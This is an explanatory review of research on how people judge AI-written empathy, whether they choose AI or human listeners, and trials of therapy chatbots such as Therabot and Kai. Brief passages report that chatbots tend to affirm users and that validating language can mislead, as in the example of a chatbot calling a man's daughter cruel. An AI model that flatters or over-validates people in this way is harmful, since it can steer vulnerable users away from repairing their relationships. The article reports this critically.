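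The man whose daughter hasn't invited him, like the bereaved woman, can check against his own experience whether a reply shows understanding, but he can't check whether whoever wrote it felt any emotion. The result counts against the idea that people simply mark down anything labelled as AI, since a general prejudice should have lowered the ratings of understanding too.

In Yin's data, too, the "AI" label lowered recipients' sense of connection to whoever had replied (d of nearly 0.6) more than it lowered their ratings of how accurately the reply captured what they had said (d of about 0.2).

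#### Suspected help from AI

Some participants who were told that a human wrote their reply suspected that AI had helped, although nobody had suggested this. The more they suspected it, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply.

Suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings, however, because people who found the reply hollow for some other reason might have concluded that an AI was involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) avoided this problem by randomly assigning readers to see the same medical advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI, or a human with AI, with about 350 readers for each label. Compared with the "human" label, the "AI" label lowered empathy ratings by a d of 0.27, and the mixed label lowered them by nearly as much (0.26). If people judge comfort the same way, a friend who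 admits to tidying up a condolence letter with ChatGPT may seem less empathetic, even if they wrote most of it themselves.

#### Waiting for a human

Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a slower human one. Many chose to wait, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or weeks. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

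Some people were even willing to wait for a human who would read their story and not reply. This suggests that they valued having a human read it, whether because a human can feel something or because reading takes a human effort. The quality of the reply can't explain their choice, since they wouldn't get one. But someone who says in an online study that she would wait two weeks might well use ChatGPT the same night if she were really upset.

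#### A student replication

Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first study for a class and published the result on 15 December 2025. She used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4. After exclusions, she had 272 participants, just about enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

The AI penalty appeared again, with a d of 0.47. Zhao notes that this is larger than the original 0.34, but the sample is too small to establish that the penalty has grown, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Her statistical output gives average empathy ratings of 9.2 out of 10 for replies labelled as human and 8.5 for those labelled as AI. Her text instead gives 8.9 and 8.0, a gap in the same direction. Even people who thought they were reading an AI's reply found it very empathic.

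As in Rubin's later study, the penalty was clear for sharing and caring but not for understanding. The understanding result was close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, though, so a small penalty might have shown up in a larger sample. People who suspected AI help gave slightly lower ratings to supposedly human replies, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Zhao suggests that people may now find it more acceptable to write with AI's help. Her sample may also have been too small to detect the effect.

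### Relationship advice

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg got a different result in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (February 2026). They used existing texts in which people or GPT-4 advised a friend whose relationship might be about to end. They chose the 50 human and 50 AI texts that earlier readers had found most convincingly human, all from a set written under instructions to sound human.

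In the first experiment, each participant read five of these texts and was told that humans wrote them all, that an AI wrote them all, or nothing about who wrote them. Participants rated the quality of the advice and whether its author seemed to understand the friend, share similar emotions and want to help. They rated the AI's advice higher for quality (d = 0.41), understanding (d = 0.50) and caring (d = 0.34), with no clear difference for emotional sharing. The label had no statistically significant effect on any of the four ratings.

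One possible reason is that people barely noticed the label. At the end of the study, 288 of the 931 participants (31%) could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. The researchers excluded them, so they did not directly affect the result. But if nearly a third had forgotten the label, many of the others may not have been thinking about it while they read.

The 31% figure overstates the problem for the people who were told "AI". If the three groups started out equal, only about 14% of that group failed, compared with about 30% of the "human" group and half of those who were told nothing. Most of the "AI" group evidently remembered being told the advice came from a machine, and it didn't bother them much.

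The "AI" label may have bothered raters slightly. On all four questions, they gave advice lower average ratings when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human", whoever had written it. The eight differences are small and not independent of one another, but they look more like a weak penalty than no penalty.

The second experiment made the label much harder to miss by repeating it on every page with a picture of a person or a robot. This time the failure rate was 17%, and the "AI" label clearly lowered ratings of quality (d = 0.26) and emotional sharing (d = 0.21). Festor and colleagues report no significant effect on ratings of understanding and caring, but they used a stricter cut-off than most psychologists do, and the drops in both ratings would be significant by the usual standard.

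Their conclusion that people judge advice mainly by its language, not its supposed author, is still fair. Participants in the second experiment rated the AI's texts higher for quality (d = 0.53), a difference about twice the effect of the label. But this doesn't contradict Rubin and colleagues, who never compared AI writing with human writing. People can prefer a chatbot's advice whatever its label and still like it a little less when they know a chatbot wrote it. The two papers' findings conflict only on the size of that penalty.

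### Why the size of the penalty varies

| Study | Who rated the replies | How they learned the supposed source | Penalty for the "AI" label (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues | Recipients | Told when they received the reply | 0.49 (feeling heard) |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Recipients | Told before writing, then waited for their "partner" | 0.34 (empathy) |
| Zhao | Recipients | As in Rubin's study | 0.47 (empathy) |
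| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Onlookers | Reminded three times | About 0.15, possibly chance (quality) |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Onlookers | Reminded on every page, with a picture | 0.26 (quality) |

The strength of the label probably explains part of the variation. Festor's two experiments used the same kind of texts and participants, but the penalty was clear only when the label was more prominent. Rubin's label was stronger still, because participants spent a minute imagining either a person typing or a computer at work. But the difference between Festor's two experiments is small and could be partly due to chance.

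Whether people are reading about their own troubles also seems to matter. Festor's participants judged advice about somebody else's relationship and imagined how satisfied they would be if they received it. People in that position can admire good wording without needing anyone to care about them. Festor and colleagues accept that people in acute need might react differently.

Ovsyannikova's participants were onlookers too, and they still favoured AI when they knew the source. The AI's lead over the crisis volunteers in compassion ratings fell from 0.83 points on a five-point scale to 0.38 when the labels were shown. In another experiment, where every reply was correctly labelled, the AI's largest lead was for caring (d = 1.02). This need not contradict Rubin's result, because the caring questions were about what the reply expressed, such as concern or an offer of support. A reader can agree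 that a reply expresses a lot of concern while believing that the AI feels none.

People were less accepting of AI in a study covered by PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*. They read transcripts of therapy sessions and, when they knew the true sources, rated the human transcripts well above the AI ones for empathy, accuracy and professionalism. Perhaps people expect more of a therapist than of a stranger who answers a message, or perhaps a whole session gives them more reason to care who is speaking.

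The AI label may also matter less for advice than for comfort, because someone can judge a suggestion to wait a week before phoning an ex without knowing who made it. Rubin's comparison of the three kinds of reply supports this, and Festor's second experiment fits it, since emotional sharing was one of the two ratings that clearly fell. But Festor and colleagues describe an earlier study by Osborne and Bailey in which people liked ChatGPT's advice less once they knew its source.

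Festor and colleagues also suggest that people have become used to AI and no longer mark it down. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Festor's data were already complete when Rubin's paper came out, and Zhao's replication found a penalty after that.

The penalty for an AI label seems to be largest when people read a reply to their own troubles, the reply claims to share their feelings or care about them, and they are thinking about who wrote it. The evidence is better for the last two conditions, because researchers varied them within a single project. None of these studies compared recipients with onlookers while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do so by showing each reply, with the same label, to both its recipient and a stranger.

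### The limits of a single rated message

In most of these experiments, the human reply comes from a stranger who writes once and never meets the recipient. The man with the uninvited daughter may instead be choosing between a chatbot and his sister, who was at the last family argument, or he may have nobody else to talk to. An AI that replies as well as a stranger might be much worse than his sister but much better than having nobody.

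People who open ChatGPT know they are talking to an AI, so the replies they get belong in the right-hand column of the table. The experiments with false labels explain why a reply might feel less comforting to them than the same words would if they thought a person had written them. But the comparison between correctly labelled replies is closer to their situation, and in Yin's experiment people rated those AI and human replies about equally. That result doesn't show which of the two people would choose.

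Labelling a reply as AI also can't show which belief about AI makes people judge it more harshly. The label may remind people that a machine has no feelings, that it made no effort, that it makes mistakes, or that a company is storing their words. Rubin's results suggest that feelings and care matter, but they can't separate the effect of a machine's lack of feeling from that of its lack of effort. They also don't rule out that privacy worries make some people less receptive to warmth.

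People may grow closer to a partner over a longer exchange even when they think it is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students spent about 15 minutes answering increasingly personal questions and reading a partner's answers, which people or an AI had prepared in advance. Students who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it at the end than those who thought it was human (3.7 versus 4.2 out of 9), but their closeness still rose by about a point during the exchange.

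Those students also wrote shorter answers when they thought they were talking to an AI, so the label affected their behaviour as well as their ratings. But believing that a listener is an AI doesn't always make people write less. In the live conversations that Shi and colleagues studied, people wrote about 29 words per message to a chatbot and 21 to a human. The chatbot's own messages were nearly four times as long as the human listeners', which may have encouraged people to write more.

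Fifteen minutes is still a short time. An AI's formula for sympathetic replies might work very well once and become irritating by the tenth evening. Or people might stop thinking about the label as they get used to the chatbot, in which case the penalty would shrink.

A high rating also doesn't mean that a reply helped. Ong warned the Association for Psychological Science that validating language can be harmful in the wrong context. If a chatbot told the man that he had every right to be hurt and that his daughter was being cruel, he might rate the reply 9 out of 10 for empathy and then not ring her before the wedding.

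## Whom people choose to confide in, and how experience changes the choice

A chef who has shouted at her apprentice until he cried may want to tell a person about it, even if she expects a chatbot to reply more kindly than most people would. Or she may choose the chatbot because it can't think less of her. Ratings of replies don't show which she would choose, so two teams of psychologists let people decide. People chose a human most of the time in one team's studies and an AI most of the time in the other's.

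### Choosing who writes a single reply

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies. In the first, 152 people read twenty short descriptions of suffering, such as arriving to visit a father and finding that he had died in his sleep, and imagined each one happening to them. After each description, they drew a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a sympathetic reply. Five research assistants had written the replies in the human deck beforehand, and GPT-4o had generated those in the AI deck.

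People drew from the human deck 57.1% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale for qualities such as empathy and comfort. The same pattern appeared in the other three studies.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 152 online volunteers | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
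| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy) |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and highly rated online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy) |
| 4 | 148 online volunteers | Other online volunteers | 58.4% | 0.26 (empathy) |

The fourth study is the most realistic. Participants described six events from their own lives for which they would have liked some empathy and chose a source for each, knowing they would later receive real replies to two. The AI's lead was much smaller in this study than in the first two, and it nearly disappeared in the third, where the human writers were good at expressing empathy.

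Someone can think a chatbot writes better and still want a human, though Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox. The chef may care that a person knows what she did. Readers also didn't reliably rate the AI's replies above those of skilled human writers on how authentic they felt or how connected readers felt to their author.

The studies are relevant to Perry's argument that sympathy means more when it takes someone effort. Replies that seemed to have taken more effort also seemed more empathic, and in two of the three studies that compared this link across sources, it was stronger for human replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Some may have judged the AI's effort by how much work the text would have taken a person.

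The preference for humans was also weak. In the second study, 69% of students drew mostly human replies, 14% split evenly and 16% drew mostly AI ones. If every student had chosen at random, with a 58% chance of picking a human reply on each draw, the figures would have been about 69%, 14% and 17%. Few of those students can have had a firm rule against AI, and most seem to have tried both decks. Preferences varied more in the fourth study, where the events were real, with 48% mostly choosing humans, 26% mostly choosing AI and 26% splitting evenly.

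People in the fourth study rated only the replies they had asked for, so the comparison between AI and human replies covers only the 119 people who chose each at least once. The finding that people rate AI higher therefore leaves out those most reluctant to use it, who chose a human for all six events.

### Choosing a listener for a conversation

Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by sometimes giving people the listener they had not chosen. Their first three studies, run between March 2025 and April 2026, began in much the same way. A total of 1,894 paid online participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and described it in a few sentences. They rated what it would be like to tell an AI and to tell another participant, and said which they would prefer. In the first study, 75.5% chose the AI, compared with 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third.

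The two groups of choosers had very different beliefs. The table shows which listener got the higher average rating, and by how many points out of seven.

| Belief about the listener | Everyone | People who chose the AI | People who chose the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives emotional support | Human, by 0.79 | Human, by 0.10 | Human, by 2.24 |
| Doesn't judge | AI, by 1.32 | AI, by 1.93 | No clear difference |
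| Keeps things confidential | AI, by 0.39 | AI, by 1.04 | Human, by 0.97 |
| Gives good advice | No clear difference | AI, by 0.63 | Human, by 1.26 |

People who chose the AI mostly wanted to avoid being judged and thought they would lose little support by not choosing a human. People who chose the human expected far more support from a person and weren't worried about judgement. The emotional support score averages six statements, including "I will feel understood" and "I will feel close to the partner", so it doesn't show whether these people doubted a machine's understanding or its capacity to care.

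Each group also rated its own chosen listener as more confidential, by about a point. Neither group had much evidence for this, since the human was a stranger and the researchers described the conversation as anonymous and confidential in either case. Some people may have rated their favourite higher on everything. But the pattern also appeared in the second and third studies, where people rated the listeners before choosing, so they weren't just justifying a choice already made.

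#### How much each belief mattered

Shi and colleagues estimated how strongly each belief predicted choosing the human, with the other three held constant, and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the number the odds are multiplied by when a predictor goes up by one unit.

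For emotional support, the odds ratio was 3.25. If someone had an even chance of choosing the human, and her rating of the human's support relative to the AI's rose by one unit, her odds of choosing the human would rise from 1 to 3.25, which is a 76% chance (3.25 ÷ 4.25). The last column starts from a one-in-three chance, which is close to the share of participants who chose the human.

| Belief in the human's advantage | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing the human, starting from 50% | Starting from 33% |
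| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | 3.25 | 76% | 62% |
| Nonjudgment | 2.25 | 69% | 53% |
| Advice | 1.40 | 58% | 41% |
| Confidentiality | 1.36 | 58% | 40% |

Shi and colleagues don't define the unit, but their notation implies that it is one standard deviation of the gap between a person's two ratings. For emotional support, that is about 1.8 points on the seven-point scale, so the rise from 50% to 76% requires quite a large change in a person's ratings.

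Confidentiality was the weakest of the four, but this is poor evidence that privacy matters little in ordinary life, because an anonymous stranger has nobody to tell. If the chef's alternative to an AI were her sous-chef, who works beside the apprentice every day, confidentiality might be her main concern.

### Getting the listener they did not choose

In the second and third studies, participants then had a five-minute text conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to an AI or a human listener, regardless of which they had chosen, and told them which it was. Some people therefore got the listener they had chosen and others didn't, a difference psychologists call choice congruence. The AI was GPT-4o in the second study and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the third. The human listener was another volunteer, with the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The main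 comparisons cover 944 people.

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who talked to it were much happier with the conversation than those who talked to a human instead. They rated the conversation 0.72 points higher for empathy, 1.09 for enjoyment, 1.15 for wanting to continue and 1.22 for satisfaction.

People who had wanted a human but got the AI were more satisfied than people with human listeners, by about half a point, but their ratings for empathy, enjoyment and wanting to continue were not clearly higher or lower. The AI did better on every measure only among people who had chosen it. For people who talked to a human, getting their choice made no clear difference.

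The AI's replies don't seem to explain the gap. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the replies for empathy, and the scores were practically the same whether or not the person had chosen the AI. The two groups apparently received equally warm replies but experienced them differently. An empathy score could miss subtler differences, such as vaguer replies to people who disclosed less.

These results are consistent with AI's lead in blind comparisons, where raters couldn't favor a source because they didn't know who wrote each reply. They also suggest that the near tie between correctly labelled replies in Yin's experiment hides a difference between people who welcome an AI listener and get the full benefit of its fluency, and people who would have preferred a person.

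The experiment doesn't show that letting people choose makes AI support work better. Participants were randomly assigned a listener, but their preferences were their own, and people who like chatbots might have rated the AI just as highly if nobody had asked what they preferred. To test the effect of choice, researchers would have to offer a choice to some people and not to others. In ordinary mental health care, getting one's preference seems to help a little. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* pooled treatment trials and found that patients who chose their treatment, or were matched to the one they preferred, ended up slightly less depressed (d = 0.17).

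### What five minutes changed

Talking to the AI raised people's ratings of its emotional support by 1.07 points and of its freedom from judgement by 0.52. People who had originally wanted a human now found the AI about as supportive as people who had preferred the AI expected it to be beforehand. If the chef avoids chatbots because she expects stilted, useless sympathy, talking to one for five minutes might well change that expectation.

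People who had a human listener also found that listener less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.23 points, which is more than twice the AI's gain. But people who had asked for a human got less emotional support than they had hoped for, by 0.69 points.

After the conversation, 70.1% of participants who had talked to an AI said they would rather talk to an AI about their next significant emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that interacting with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. The gap looks different when compared with the same people's choices before the conversation, which can be calculated from the group sizes in the paper.

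| Listener | Chose an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Human (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

Most of the gap comes from people who met a human and then shifted towards choosing humans. Those who met the AI hardly shifted overall, though two thirds were already in favour of AI, which left less room for change. The human option was also worded a little differently, as "another participant" before and "a human stranger" after, but this should, if anything, have made the human less attractive the second time. The result supports the claim that people tend to go back to the kind of listener they have just had, and gives weaker support to the idea that AI is especially attractive.

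That idea is central to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an essay by several of the same researchers. They describe support-seeking as path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely. In their account, people open a chatbot for a practical task, mention a feeling, get a surprisingly good response and come back for more. The chef might ask for help with next week's rota and end up explaining why the apprentice isn't on it. They argue that the effect is stronger for AI than for human confidants because a chatbot is always available and never tired. This is plausible over months, since friends are sometimes busy, but the effect did not appear over five minutes, when both listeners were equally available.

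### A month of daily conversations

The fourth study, run with OpenAI, tested whether preferences shift over a longer period. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for; non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped technology; or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick more than one answer, so the two sets of figures overlap.

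| Daily topic | Would choose AI: start | End | Would choose a human: start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Preferences moved towards AI only in the groups whose conversations could turn personal. The non-personal group, which spent a month discussing history and technology, barely changed. In the personal group, the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the preference for humans fell by 10.3. The essay reports these figures as percentage changes, but relative to the starting levels, the preference for AI grew by more than a third and the preference for humans fell by an eighth. In the open-ended group, the fall in the preference for humans was not clearly different from the small change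 in the non-personal group.

Far more people still chose humans than AI after a month of personal conversations. Because people could choose both, some of the gain for AI may come from those who added a chatbot without dropping any humans.

People were also more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or if they had often told it their problems, even after controlling for topic and initial preference. Validation may not have caused this, since people who are warming to a chatbot tell it more, which gives it more feelings to validate.

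Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the same trial's results on loneliness and dependence in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They note that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could account for some changes. This matters less for comparisons with the non-personal group, which lived through the same month. They also found that participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with little change over the four weeks. People became more willing to say they would confide in an AI, but they didn't spend more time talking to it than the researchers had asked for.

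These results call for caution because the researchers analysed fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding most of the rest for skipping tasks or surveys. People who disliked confiding in ChatGPT every day were probably more likely to drop out. The groups also differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment seldom produces such a wide gap in groups of this size, and uneven dropout might explain it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference, which helps but can't recover the missing data from people who left.

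### Why the two papers disagree about the first choice

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Inzlicht, Perry and others, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they rate AI's empathy higher or have to wait for a person. Wenger's results fit that summary, but those of Shi's first three studies don't. The difference probably reflects the options people were given more than any change in their attitude toward AI.

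Wenger's participants chose who would write them a single message. In the first three studies, the humans had written their replies in advance and would never learn anything about the reader, so participants had no one to feel embarrassed in front of. Shi's participants expected to tell a live stranger about a real experience and see the stranger's response. Shi and colleagues suggest that this made the risk of judgement more vivid, which fits how strongly judgement influenced people's choices. Wenger's fourth study falls in between, since a real person read each story, but only once and out of sight.

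The studies also differed in who the "human" was. In Shi's first three studies, it was another participant, while the month-long trial did not specify. At the start of that trial, 82% said they would choose a human for personal issues and 25% an AI, nearly the reverse of the choices in the other three studies. Many were presumably thinking of a partner, a friend or a therapist. People tend to prefer a human to an AI when the human is a professional. In an experiment reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap*, participants viewed human counselling experts more favourably than an AI counsellor and were more willing to try their service and pay for it.

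The number of choices may also matter. Wenger's participants made six to twenty choices each and could satisfy their curiosity about both sources, which pulls the average towards 50%. Shi's participants chose only once, so they couldn't try both.

None of this has been tested directly. An experiment could vary whether people are offered a single reply or a conversation, and whether the human is described as a stranger or a friend.

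### Is hesitation only unfamiliarity?

If a short conversation can improve opinions of AI among people who would have preferred a human, perhaps most hesitation comes from never having tried it. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. In the summer of 2024, they asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to discuss their struggles, stress, health or social lives, or to try to befriend it. Another 60 people carried on as usual. After five weeks, everyone rated how their comfort with each use had changed, from –2 (much less comfortable) to +2 (much more comfortable).

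| Use of AI | Asked to confide in it | Carried on as usual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking through personal struggles | +0.45 | +0.07 |
| Managing stress | +0.58 | +0.17 |
| Help with social situations | +0.64 | +0.08 |
| Talking about health | +0.56 | +0.13 |
| Companionship | –0.21 | –0.15 |

The people who confided in the AI also came to see it as more empathic. Many had expected little or nothing, and one wrote that "going in I didn't expect much at all". Their low opinion of machine empathy was partly a guess, which they corrected after confiding in the AI.

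But people became no more comfortable with AI companionship, although the researchers had suggested building a friendship with the AI as one of its uses. Practice seems to have made people more willing to use AI for help with a problem without making them want it as a friend. If they had been reluctant only because AI was unfamiliar, their reluctance should have faded for both uses. The group that confided in the AI also continued, on average, to disagree that AI can replace human emotional support.

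The month-long trial is consistent with this. Nearly half its participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, yet four in five preferred a human for personal matters. Four more weeks of impersonal chat did not change that preference. Confiding in AI made people more willing to choose it, but wary people are the least likely to try. Even in the group that had personal conversations, more than half did not choose AI at the end.

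The share of participants choosing AI fell from 69.6% to 63.2% between Shi's second and third studies, even as the public grew more familiar with AI. The studies were six months apart and used the same recruitment site and questions.

Using an AI is also a poor way to find out whether it is private. The chef can tell within five minutes whether a reply is kind, but a pleasant conversation isn't evidence of what the company will do with her words. In Chandra's study, the researchers could read the conversations and reminded participants not to identify themselves, so people grew comfortable under conditions that most users don't have.

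#### Volunteers, strangers and stated preferences

All these participants were students or paid volunteers, and the month-long studies needed people willing to talk to a chatbot nearly every day. The British adults who told YouGov they would never discuss their mental health with a chatbot are unlikely to have signed up. Experience changed the minds of people who were willing to try a chatbot, but it is unclear what effect it would have on people who refuse.

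Strangers are also a weak human alternative to AI. After one conversation, people thought a stranger was better able to withhold judgment than they had expected, but no more supportive. Relationships have longer to develop. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which texting with an unfamiliar student eased loneliness more than texting with a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. The chef's real alternative might be a brother who worked in kitchens and once did the same thing, but no study here compared an AI with someone like him.

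Forcing people to pick one listener may also exaggerate the conflict. *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?* asked 82 Australian adults what they would ideally use in future. Of these, 52% wanted both AI and professionals, 27% only professionals and 20% only AI. Someone can prefer her therapist and still be content to use a chatbot between appointments, so a preference for humans doesn't necessarily mean hesitation about AI.

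Shi's studies measured what people said they would do, and Sheeran and Webb's work on intentions suggests that behaviour would change less than stated preferences do. The nearest thing to evidence on behaviour comes from Ueda and colleagues, who asked 511 users of AI mental health support whether their visits to professionals had changed since they started using it. All of them had seen a professional at some point. Visits became less frequent for 28%, became more frequent for 14% and stayed about the same for 57%. Half of the heavy users reported fewer visits.

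Among people still in therapy, more reported an increase (26%) than a decrease (16%). Most of the decline came from people who were no longer seeing anyone, and they may have stopped because they felt better, ran out of money or disliked the therapist. Ueda's survey did not cover their reasons, so the decline does not show that experience with AI draws people away from human care.

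## Whether AI support meets deeper emotional needs

A divorced lorry driver talks to a chatbot from his cab most nights. His sister says a machine can't give him what he really needs. She may be right, but nobody can test her claim without first specifying what he needs. It could be any of at least five things, and the evidence on them is very uneven.

| What he might need | How researchers can measure it | Evidence so far |
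| --- | --- | --- |
| To feel better tonight | Ratings of mood or helpfulness around the time of a conversation | Plenty, mostly from users' own reports |
| To be less depressed or anxious in a month or two | Symptom questionnaires, after random assignment to a chatbot or something else | Several trials, mostly of therapy chatbots |
| To work well with whoever is helping him | Questionnaires about trust, warmth and shared goals | Good scores, but few direct comparisons with humans |
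| To be less lonely by winter | Loneliness scales and reports of time spent with people | Trials of a few weeks |
| To be known by someone who will still be there in ten years | No agreed measure | None |

### Relief in the moment

AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* covers a 2025 national survey, which estimated that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. Of these users, 91.7% found the advice helpful. AJMC suggests that this high rating may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm people.

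The tone of people's messages is another clue to how they feel. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), researchers gave 45 university students either a therapy chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot or a web page to help them practise mindfulness. The therapy chatbot taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle with strong emotions. Messages to it became much more positive than messages to the general-purpose chatbot (d = 0.99). But each group had only about 15 students, and the groups differed less on questionnaires about mindfulness and handling emotions, so the therapy chatbot may have cheered students up without changing much else.

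### Fewer symptoms

The best-known trial tested Therabot. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and 104 to a waiting list. Only seven people dropped out over eight weeks, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

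Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, a standardized effect size (d) of about 0.6. The estimated effects on anxiety (0.84) and worries about weight (0.82) were larger, though the true effects could plausibly range from small to very large. The advantage remained four weeks after the daily prompts stopped.

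A treatment can easily outperform a waiting list because people on the list know they are getting nothing, while Therabot's users got exercises, daily reminders and the feeling of having started treatment. The trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of sympathetic replies. The volunteers may also have been unusually open to AI, and about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment.

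For some people, however, a waiting list is the right comparison. National Elf Service cites the head of an English mental health trust, who told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy now exceed a year. If the driver's doctor has just put him on such a list, he needs to know whether a chatbot is better than waiting, and the trial suggests it could be.

#### Against group therapy

In a larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of the therapy chatbot Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety fell more and well-being rose more with Kai than with group therapy. Among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of Kai's users dropped below that level, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list, according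 to ConsultantLive.

This doesn't show that chatbots generally do better than psychologists. Dolan's (2026) *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that the group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so Kai beat a treatment that wasn't working for anxiety. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports no advantage for Kai over group therapy on depression. Neither treatment clearly helped with post-traumatic stress.

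The students in group therapy also had to share their therapist. They met for 90 minutes a week, about as long as the average of 83 minutes a week that Kai's users spent with the chatbot, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But Kai's users had that time to themselves and could choose when to use it.

Shoshani, the lead researcher, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai and so has an interest in the result. Kai also combines AI with human support. According to a university statement on EurekAlert!, a human support team is available at all hours, and the system alerts the team to signs of acute distress.

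#### Against individual counsellors

A small Chinese trial compared a chatbot with one-to-one human help, and told everyone their therapist was an AI so that the label wouldn't affect the comparison. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), 30 young adults had four weeks of text sessions with a chatbot, 30 had sessions with trained psychology and psychiatry students posing as a chatbot, and 30 had no treatment. Neither kind of help clearly reduced anxiety more than no treatment in the main analysis. But people who had unknowingly talked to a human felt they had benefited more than the chatbot users did, and described their sessions as more flexible, personal and emotionally supportive.

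The participants didn't know a human was there, so they can't have been giving credit for a human's feelings or effort. The students must have held better conversations. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the trial took place in 2024, and the researchers allowed access only during scheduled sessions, which removed the advantage of constant availability. A current model might well have matched the students.

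Newer AI systems can do well on therapeutic technique. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents made by the company Limbic scored higher than licensed therapists on a standard scale of skill in cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*, 227 adults each had one text session, and only six human therapists took part. Limbic ran the study, and therapists who normally work face to face may be less skilful in writing. The scale also measures how well someone conducts a session, not whether the patient later improves.

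PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* reports that when another group of researchers had chatbots conduct whole sessions, the chatbots managed the basics but struggled to adapt to individuals. None of these studies compared a chatbot with months of individual therapy from a qualified professional, which is what many people have in mind when they say a machine can't replace a therapist.

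#### Therapy chatbots and ChatGPT

Trials of Therabot and Kai may not apply to the driver if he is using ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no treatment for three weeks. They told the ChatGPT group to talk about whatever was bothering them.

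The table compares the main results with those of the two larger trials. "Extra fall" is how much more symptoms fell with the chatbot than with the alternative.

| Tool | Compared with | Extra fall in depression (27-point scale) | Extra fall in anxiety (21-point scale) | Missing data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 | d = 0.84, on another scale | 7 of 210 people withdrew by week 8 |
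| Kai | Waiting list | 2.0 | 2.2 | About 35% at the three-month follow-up |
| Kai | Group therapy | No clear difference | 2.2 | About 35% at the three-month follow-up |
| ChatMind | No treatment | 2.7 | 2.0, possibly chance | 36% of users after three weeks |
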